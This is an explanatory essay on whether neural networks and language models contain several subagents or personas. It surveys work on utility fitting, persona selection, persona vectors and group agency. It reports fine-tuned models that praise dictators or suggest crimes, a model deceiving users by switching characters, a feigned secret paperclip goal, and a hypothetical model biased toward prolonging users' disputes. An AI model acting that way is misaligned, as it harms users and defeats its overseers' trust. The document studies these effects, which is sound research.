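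Even the smallest number of rankings that can explain a person's choices doesn't measure how many considerations moved the person. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows one rule based on one ranking by price, but explaining their choices among 16 wines takes four rankings. If a voter always picks the middle candidate when the candidates are ordered from left to right, explaining the voter's choices takes almost as many rankings as there are candidates. Kalai and colleagues think a better explanation is that the voter balances two opposed considerations every time. Their method can't express that, because it lets only one ranking decide each choice.

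*Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* covers models in which several utility functions combine to determine each choice. Under certain assumptions, such a model generally needs at most five utility functions for every "mistake", meaning a departure from what one consistent chooser would do. Explaining ten mistakes could therefore take up to fifty utility functions.

Describing a network as a group of subagents explains its choices only if we limit the group's size and fix how its members combine before looking at those choices. The description should then predict choices we didn't use to construct it.

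### Does one ranking fit a language model?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this kind of test to 23 language models with the group limited to one. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They asked in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. Then they fitted a utility function with some randomness in it:

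P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The formula predicted larger models' choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They conclude that language models have developed value systems of their own.

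The models could answer only "A" or "B", though, so they couldn't refuse to trade. A veto committee can be recognized because it refuses to trade in either direction. A committee forced to choose might split its answers evenly and look like an indifferent agent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reply that one ranking isn't enough. They gave seven openly available models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, or which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C, each at least half the time. If its choices come from one ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item, it must pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B or B over C, whichever is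 more frequent. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

This doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, whose formula lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A has the highest average utility, followed by B and then C, but A's utility varies a lot while the other two hardly vary. B will then beat C almost every time, and A will beat C less reliably, which breaks the rule even though there is only one ranking. A cycle is stronger evidence, because under that formula the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS-20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

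Anyone judging consistency therefore needs to say which standard they are using. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests models on seven moral principles against two standards. The weaker standard requires a model to follow a single ranking at least half the time on every pair of principles, and the stricter one requires at least 90% of the time.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which the language model picks one of up to five rankings at random and then chooses by it, with some noise. This model usually predicted the choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which counts a rarely used ranking as less than one.

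| Model | Who to sacrifice | Which city is larger |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The numbers near five are the least reliable. Five was the maximum, and when Chawla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. The fit for Qwen 2.5 on the moral question also had technical problems. The numbers also aren't counts of agents, since the choices of a large crowd of people on the same moral dilemmas gave a value of only 2.57.

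The city rankings are the hardest to interpret as subagents. DeepSeek-R1 14B had two rankings that put Denver third among the cities and a more common one that put it 41st, but it is implausible that the model contains a subagent devoted to Denver. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, yet they interpret the moral rankings, which look the same statistically, as distinct systems of value in a "parliament of thoughts". They accept that their rankings need independent confirmation, for example from the models' activations, and claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

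Other tests give mixed results too. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for avoiding cycles but failed a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the sort of condition the diner breaks when frog's legs appear on the menu. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a given person would pay for various things in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. The gap between the prices of two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, but the models were judging someone else's preferences and could make ordinary mistakes about them.

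Even a ranking that predicts a model's choices very well may not be a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, as Mazeika and colleagues did, which on average predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

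The models could have done better work, since judges preferred their output 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman told the models how important it was to perform well. The models also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so the promised outcome could affect their work. They may not have believed in the sponsor. But a utility function is a weak basis for attributing a goal if it predicts what a model picks from a list but not how hard the model works to get it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system, but warns against treating a pass as evidence of a stable utility function. It also points out that the classical theory behind the tests assumes a single agent, so they are a poor way to find out whether there is one.

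### Subagents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, start from a network's output probabilities instead of its choices between pairs. They define an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which for a language model can be the possible next tokens. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. They chose the logarithm because training a language model raises the log-probability of its training text.

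Several agents combine into one by a weighted geometric mean, known as logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

The weights β add up to one, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An agent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher when outcomes follow the pool's probabilities than when they follow its own.

Take two agents with equal weights and three possible outcomes. One gives them probabilities of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and the other gives (0.90, 0.03, 0.07). The geometric means are 0.900, 0.046 and 0.046, and after rescaling the pool is about (0.908, 0.046, 0.046). The first agent's expected utility on its own is

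0.90 ln 0.90 + 0.07 ln 0.07 + 0.03 ln 0.03 ≈ −0.386

Weighting the same logarithms by the pool's unrounded probabilities gives −0.381. By symmetry, the other agent gains the same amount. Both agents favour the first outcome and disagree about the rest. A geometric mean takes probability away from any outcome that either agent thinks unlikely, so the first outcome gains probability.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that two different agents can never both gain when there are only two outcomes. If one agent gives outcome A a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.8, the pooled probability is about 0.857. Both agents want A to happen as often as possible, so the second gains and the first loses. If the agents favour different outcomes, both lose.

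They also prove that linear pooling, which takes an ordinary weighted average of the members' probabilities, can never benefit every member of a group. In the example with three outcomes, the average is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and each agent's expected utility falls from −0.386 to −0.403. Averaging is equivalent to picking an agent at random and using its distribution, and each agent does worse when the other is picked. More generally, an average of different distributions is more spread out than those distributions are on average, while an agent gains only when outcomes concentrate on what it favours.

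The choice of pooling rule also affects how to interpret the inconsistencies that Chawla and colleagues found in language models. Their mixture picks one ranking at random for each answer, which is linear pooling. Under logarithmic pooling, several rankings with fixed scores would average into one ranking, and no cycles could appear. So if the inconsistencies do come from subagents, they suggest that the subagents take turns. Lee, Kondor and Ngo have proved that such a group can't leave every member better off.

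It is also debatable whether these agents want anything. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance needn't hope for rain. By this measure of utility, an agent that gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 would be best off if that outcome always happened, so it isn't clear why it gives the other 10% to outcomes it likes less. Lee, Kondor and Ngo borrow from active inference, a theory of the brain, the idea that agents predict the outcomes they favour. Whether these agents want anything depends largely on whether one accepts that idea.

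Their factoring theorem shows that, within their framework, any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is the pool of any number of different subagents, from two upwards. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is the pool of (0.667, 0.2, 0.133) and (0.333, 0.4, 0.267) with equal weights. Doubling the 0.5 gives the first subagent and halving it gives the second, once each set of numbers is rescaled to add up to one. The doubling and halving cancel in the pool. Other factors, such as three, would also work, as would changing a different outcome, so there are infinitely many such pairs.

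We can even choose some of the subagents in advance. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that, for any distributions we choose, we can find others so that pooling them all gives the original distribution. We could therefore always describe a language model's next-token probabilities as a pool that includes a subagent that favors tea, provided that the other subagents offset this preference.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the subagents gain from being pooled. In the example with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first agent's expected utility falls from −0.861 to −1.089 and the second's from −1.085 to −1.089. Some sets of agents can't all gain under any choice of weights, and no agent can gain by joining a pool that treats all outcomes as equally likely. Distributions that let every subagent gain still do so after a small enough change. But even when every subagent gains, splitting one of them further may produce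 parts that would be better off alone.

### Suppressing an unwanted persona

Lee, Kondor and Ngo apply their theory to the claim that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile persona. Some forum users call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. In the theory, each persona is a subagent with a weight, and the training raises the weight of the helpful one.

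In a simple example with made-up numbers, the model's reply can be polite or rude. Under logarithmic pooling, the log-odds of a polite reply are the weighted average of the personas' log-odds, which are +2 for the helpful persona, −2 for the hostile one and 0 for a neutral one. Raising the helpful persona's weight by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the average. To keep the model's overall behaviour the same, this increase must be offset, for instance by raising the hostile persona's weight by 0.1. The neutral persona's weight then falls by 0.2, because the weights must sum to 1.

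The general theorem has the same form. If the helpful persona gains weight and the model's output changes less than that increase alone would cause, then hostile personas must gain influence or other friendly ones must lose it. The theorem assumes that the personas stay fixed while their weights change, and that the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. It also assumes that something keeps the output close to where it was. Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but training a model to be helpful is meant to change what it does.

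Lee, Kondor and Ngo add a special case with a single hostile persona. They assume that none of the friendly or neutral personas loses weight, and conclude that the hostile one must gain. This can't happen, because the weights always add up to one. If the helpful persona gains and no friendly or neutral one loses, the hostile one must lose. The conclusion can hold if a neutral persona is allowed to lose weight, as in the example above.

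Lee, Kondor and Ngo's remedy is to bring out the hostile persona on purpose and then suppress it. They prove that the best small update of this kind reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than the best small update that only strengthens the helpful persona, when both are allowed the same total change in the output. It does better because it can push directly against the hostile persona. The proof covers only the best possible updates, which ordinary training may not find. They call their analysis a theoretical baseline and say that its personas need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model.

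### Parts that respond separately

Interventions can test a proposed list of subagents. If (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) came from the two subagents in the example, then disabling the first, so that the second alone determines the output, should change the output to (0.333, 0.4, 0.267). A different pair with the same pooled output would give a different result. If no ablation of the network produces any of these results, the subagents are only a mathematical description of the output, not parts of the network.

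Separate mechanisms aren't necessarily agents, however. A typical language model adds up scores for each token from many components and then converts the totals into probabilities. Lee, Kondor and Ngo point out that adding scores in this way is exactly logarithmic pooling. A component that makes full stops more likely would therefore count as a subagent that prefers full stops. Researchers could disable it and see the predicted effect, but it doesn't pursue full stops in any interesting sense, because it wouldn't look for another way to produce one if something blocked it.

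A maze-solving network comes closer. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was somewhere in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. For instance, it was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was close to where the two routes divided. Mini and colleagues describe this as several goals that depend on context.

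They found eleven channels in the network that track where the cheese is. When they overwrote activations in these channels to mark a different square, the mouse often went there, though their control was only partial. They also recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference, a vector, while the network ran. The mouse then largely ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. Alexander Turner, a member of the team, later made a similar vector that drew the mouse towards the top right, and found that the two could work when used together.

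So researchers can weaken the mouse's attraction to the cheese without destroying its attraction to the corner, which they can also strengthen. This is much better evidence for two goals than any ranking fitted to the mouse's choices. It is weaker evidence for two subagents, because the mouse can still find its way through the maze after these interventions, and nobody has shown that the network has separate machinery for navigating to cheese and to corners. We can count two subagents if we identify them by their goals. But if each subagent must have its own means of pursuing its goal, we should describe this network as one agent with two goals, at least until an experiment disables navigation to one goal but not the other.

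A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimizer, is easy to confuse with a subagent. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the people who made it did the searching for a good design.

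For Hubinger and colleagues, a learned optimiser is the trained network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm. They explicitly reject the idea, common among readers, that it is a small scheming agent inside a larger, harmless network. Showing that a network searches for plans therefore doesn't show that it contains a subagent.

The best evidence for learned search since then fits their account. The competing routes in the Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues all grow through the same connections and serve the same goal, though one could call them rival subagents. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. In positions where the program finds one best line of play, a probe could identify the program's own best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy,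 and interfering with activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose. This is evidence that the network looks ahead, though not that it compares many alternatives. Neither study found two planners with different goals in the same network.

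## Is a language model one agent or many characters?

To predict text by many authors, a language model has to keep track of what they and their characters want. In *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained only to predict text completes a story about two ex-colleagues. Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, the model has to represent that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know it.

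The model's makers then train it further on conversations between a user and an assistant, favouring the replies they like. This step, called post-training, makes one character, the Assistant, far more likely than the others whenever the text looks like such a conversation. So someone who says a language model wants something might mean the Assistant, another character such as David, or the network that produces both.

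### Role-play, selection and hidden aims

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, hold that a language model's characters can appear to have goals, but that the system producing them has none. They compare role-play to a game of twenty questions in which the model "thinks of" an object and the user tries to guess it. At the end, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it can't have chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model likewise gives some probability to every character that fits the conversation so far (a linear pool, in the terms of the pooling theory), rather than settling on one. Each new line rules some of them out.

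They were writing mainly about models without post-training. They also point out that a model could write down its object in a hidden monologue, and many current models do reason at length in writing before they answer. Such a model can commit to an object or a plan, but the commitment is in the text of one conversation and not in the weights.

Marks and colleagues agree that attributing goals to the network is risky, but they think attributing them to the Assistant is sensible. On their account, post-training provides evidence about what the Assistant is like. Each training example contains a request and a reply, and makes the Assistant more like a character who would reply that way.

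Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose the model starts out 95% confident that the Assistant is honest and 5% confident that it is malicious. An honest assistant leaves a security hole in its code 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one example of insecure code, Bayes' rule gives

P(malicious) = (0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, both characters would have supplied it equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 5%. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training only updates probabilities in this way, because post-training also teaches the model some new things.

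Others suspect that the network has aims of its own, and they often picture it as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that training can produce goal pursuit that isn't based on human characters, since reinforcement learning has produced networks with superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human examples. But they think post-training is more likely to reuse characters the model already has, because this is an easy way to fit the data. They are unsure whether this will remain true as post-training grows.

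They also describe a case in which the model needs no elaborate aims. Suppose the model can play Alice, who knows the news up to 2025, and Bob, who knows it only up to 2020. Its makers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, the model would deceive its users without any character lying, because Bob really doesn't know. Someone who understood both characters perfectly would still need to know the rule for switching between them.

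These accounts lead us to expect different things when researchers change the prompt, the training or the activations:

| Account | New prompt | Training on one kind of bad behaviour | Changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only plays roles | Any character that fits the text, with no aim common to all | A different mix of characters | No firm prediction |
| Training selects a persona | The Assistant's traits persist unless the text suggests another character | The Assistant behaves like a bad character in other areas too | Directions that represent characters in ordinary text also change the Assistant |
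| The network has hidden aims | The same aim appears behind different characters | The character may change while the aim stays | Something that serves the aim is active whoever is speaking |

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a fairly small set of examples) using 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics. Researchers call this broad change emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a list of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course.

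The persona selection account explains both results, as the example with Bayes' rule does. But Marks and colleagues published it after the discovery, so it would be more impressive if it predicted something new.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Because a score carries much less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

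They searched for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activations as combinations of a few directions, or features, from a stock of 2.1 million. They took 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning, added each one's direction to the model's activations, and kept the ten that most affected misalignment. The strongest of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

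The fine-tuned models' misbehavior looks more like a mixture of dispositions than the selection of one ready-made character. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a feature for satire did lead to factual errors. None of the models misbehaved in quite the pattern that any one of the ten features produced.

Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning needs such a representation, using the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The main directions of this difference overlapped heavily across four subject areas. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned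 answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. There was then nothing to spread, so the result can't show that the persona carries bad behaviour from one subject to others. The model also failed the comparison that defines emergent misalignment, in which insecure code should lead to more misaligned answers than the same code framed as educational. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

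*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four openly available models to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on requests and replies made from the same content did. We should expect this if training selects a persona, because a villainous reply to a user is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a villain's speech in a story.

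Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the original experiment on four large models. A judge scored answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100 for alignment:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
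| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The results for the two GPT models are easier to interpret, because both Qwen models became much less coherent after training on insecure code. Qwen3 also became much less coherent after training on secure code. After training on insecure code, only 140 of Qwen3.5's 240 answers received a usable alignment score.

### Which character, if any?

Fine-tuning on insecure code made models less consistent when playing other roles, which wouldn't be expected if it just replaced a good character with a bad one. Costa and Vicente had each of four models answer 30 questions about morality as 100 different people, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and asked every question ten times. GPT-4o's share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 48% after secure code. Across the four models,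 a measure of how consistently a character answered the same question fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code.

Costa and Vicente conclude that emergent misalignment partly involves damage to the model's ability to keep characters apart. The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so the damage wasn't a general loss of ability. However, most of the loss of consistency also occurred after harmless training. The more distinctive evidence is that, when told to play a toxic character, the misaligned models still rated care and fairness as important, whereas the original models gave them low ratings.

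Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad behaviour. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but described themselves as aligned AI systems. The description "an evil persona" therefore predicts less than it seemed to, even if a character could be a hypocrite.

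*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects the persona explanation. Fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to test questions that were closer to the centre of the training data, as measured in the original model's activations. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced a different pattern, and no single direction for misalignment carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards.

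These findings are hard to reconcile with Nadaf's report that independently trained models had very similar directions. His models were all versions of the same 14-billion-parameter network, which may explain some of the disagreement. Distance from the training data and persona features could also both play a part. A bad character might emerge more readily on questions like those in the training data.

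At most, these experiments show that narrow training can change a model's dispositions over a wide range of questions, and that directions associated with bad characters help cause this change. They don't show that one network contains several agents. The tests mostly consist of single answers to single questions, so we don't yet know whether a model that recommends robbing a bank would pursue a bad end over many steps and find another way when something blocked it.

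### Turning traits up and down

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that raises or lowers one trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy. Researchers describe a trait in words, prompt the model to answer questions with and without it, and subtract the average activations:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

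They then add α times v to the model's activations at one layer while it writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a negative one suppresses it. In *PERSONA* (2026), scores on a personality questionnaire rose almost in proportion to α for most traits. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" together raised both extraversion and agreeableness.

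*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two newer models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The paper calls a trait natural if the model already shows it strongly, steerable if the vector brings it out, and intractable if the method doesn't work. Of the 19 general personality traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B refused to write the examples needed for an "evil" vector. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model brought the trait out, although some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning.

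When Zeng and colleagues applied two persona vectors to Qwen3-8B at once, the combination sometimes weakened both traits, but only when both were steerable rather than natural. The combinations that worked gave one speaker both traits, whereas we might expect characters to take turns if each vector produced a separate one. Persona vectors therefore fit the idea of one agent with several adjustable dispositions better than that of several agents.

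They give less support to the claim that the agent has goals. Being goal-oriented was one of nine traits related to carrying out tasks, and all nine were natural in both models. But the researchers measured these traits by asking the models questions, such as how they would proceed when a teammate had stopped work near a deadline, and having another model rate the replies. A model can give a determined answer without being persistent in practice, as the models that Everitt and colleagues tested with blocks showed.

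A related direction distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. Christina Lu and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, call it the Assistant Axis. Pushing activations away from the Assistant's end makes a model behave as if it did not know it is an AI. The axis exists before post-training, when it represents helpful human characters, so post-training seems to have placed the Assistant within an existing range of characters. The Assistant is a strong default, but emotional conversations can make a model drift away from it along this axis without any deliberate intervention.

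### Aims behind the characters

An experiment by Marks and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a preference belongs to the network. They wrote a message, in the user's voice, saying that a coin would decide between two tasks. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message broke off as the coin landed, and the model had to continue it.

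Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It also favoured the more agreeable task across 50 versions of the experiment, which varied the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each. Before post-training, the same model usually gave each side a probability of about 50%. So post-training had given the network a preference that affected what it wrote even when the Assistant wasn't speaking.

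This result counts against the idea that the network is a neutral simulator, at least after post-training. But it doesn't reveal a hidden aim, because the Assistant already has this preference. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences, that it may expect events to turn out as the Assistant prefers, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over into the network's other writing. To support the shoggoth view, an experiment would have to show that the network has an aim the Assistant lacks.

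They also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without marking them as a user's message. The model treated the words as part of a programming file and continued with several lines of technical data. It behaved as a text predictor would and showed no sign of pursuing a goal.

A confession would not settle whether a model has hidden aims, either. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. The researchers find it very unlikely that training had rewarded that goal. The model probably gave this answer because it suits a fictional AI with a secret. The researchers don't think their observations overall give much evidence for or against hidden aims.

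### Weights, copies, conversations and characters

Even if we agree that there is a goal, we still have to decide what has it. Chalmers attributes it to the virtual entity tied to one conversation's memory. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have a procedure that separates their memories of work from their memories of home.

Being virtual doesn't make this entity fictional. The post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes Chalmers's argument about Amazon's shopping cart, which runs on many machines around the world but still responds when we put something in it. A language model also responds to our particular words, unlike a fictional character such as Tolkien's Frodo.

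In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these conversations and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. This omission matters less to whether the entity has goals than to whether it is conscious, because neither Dennett's account of goals nor the representational one requires consciousness.

The main rival view here, held by Marks and colleagues, is that goals belong to the Assistant, a character that appears in millions of conversations. We can compare the candidates by imagining a landlord and a tenant negotiating the rent. Each asks the same model to draft a letter, and neither conversation has access to the other.

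If we attributed the goals of both letters to the weights, the weights would want the rent to be both higher and lower, which wouldn't help us predict either letter. We could instead attribute to the weights the more general goal of helping whoever is asking. This correctly predicts that each letter will argue for its sender, but only if we also know who is asking, and that information is in the conversation.

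A running copy of the model is a worse candidate for the thing that has the goal. One machine may process both conversations at once, and a company can move a conversation to another machine between replies. If the machine had the goal, it would have two opposed goals at once and would lose one whenever a conversation moved.

Chalmers can say there are two entities with opposed quasi-desires, just as there would be if the landlord and the tenant had each hired a lawyer. This predicts both letters without contradiction. But to explain why the two entities are so alike, and why both would probably refuse to invent damage to the flat, we have to mention the weights they share or the character they both express.

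If the Assistant is a single individual, it is working for both sides without knowing it. If it is a type of character, each conversation has its own instance, and this view comes close to Chalmers's. Both instances want to help "my user", which means the landlord in one conversation and the tenant in the other.

The two views give different answers again when the tenant asks the model to play the landlord for practice. Someone who counts by conversation still finds one entity, with one memory, that is pretending to be a landlord. Someone who counts by character finds both a landlord who wants a high rent and an Assistant who wants the tenant to negotiate well. We need the landlord's goal to predict the next line of the role-play, and the Assistant's goal to predict that the role-play will stop if the tenant asks for advice.

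Suppose instead that the network's makers had trained it to keep users talking, and it worded both letters in a way that prolonged the dispute. Neither user asked for that, and the role-played landlord has no reason to want it. If the same bias appeared whichever side the model wrote for and whichever character it played, we would have good grounds for attributing that hidden aim to the weights.

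## When does a collection of networks pursue a goal as a group?

The copies of a model that wrote letters for the landlord and the tenant had no common project. But engineers also build systems in which many networks work on one task and read each other's output. People tend to describe such a system as they would a company or a country, by saying what the whole group wants. Where that description is justified, the group is a collective agent. Its members need not have the group's goal, and a group whose members all have the same goal is not necessarily a collective agent.

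### A majority that contradicts itself

Suppose three networks review a computer program. The company's rule is to release the program if and only if it works and is safe. Each network votes on whether the program works, whether it is safe, and whether to release it.

| | Does it work? | Is it safe? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network B | Yes | No | No |
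| Network C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every network correctly applies the rule that the company should release the program if it works and is safe. But different majorities hold that the program works, that it is safe, and that the company should not release it. This committee therefore has contradictory beliefs, while the one that voted for A over B, B over C and C over A had circular preferences.

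The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure treats all members alike, answers every question, and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. Then some combination of votes will make the group contradict itself. To guarantee consistency, the group has to drop at least one of these conditions. For example, the three networks could vote only on whether the program works and whether it is safe, and derive the third answer from the rule. They would then release the program, although two of the three would vote against releasing it.

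In that case, "the group decided to release it" doesn't mean that most members decided to release it, which is one reason to take groups seriously as agents. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) sets out what a group needs to count as an agent. As *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises it, the group must have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. The members don't have to share any beliefs or desires. For the three networks, the record of their votes might serve as the representation and the release rule as the motive.

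But consistency alone is easy to achieve. If network A decided everything, the group's views would never conflict, but they would just be A's. We need some way to test whether the group as a whole pursues a goal.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would have a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but we don't think it is trying to, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

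They illustrate it with a mouse on the middle square of three. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time. The two numbers swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will learn to choose left. It will also learn to choose left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that turns right out of habit will ignore both changes.

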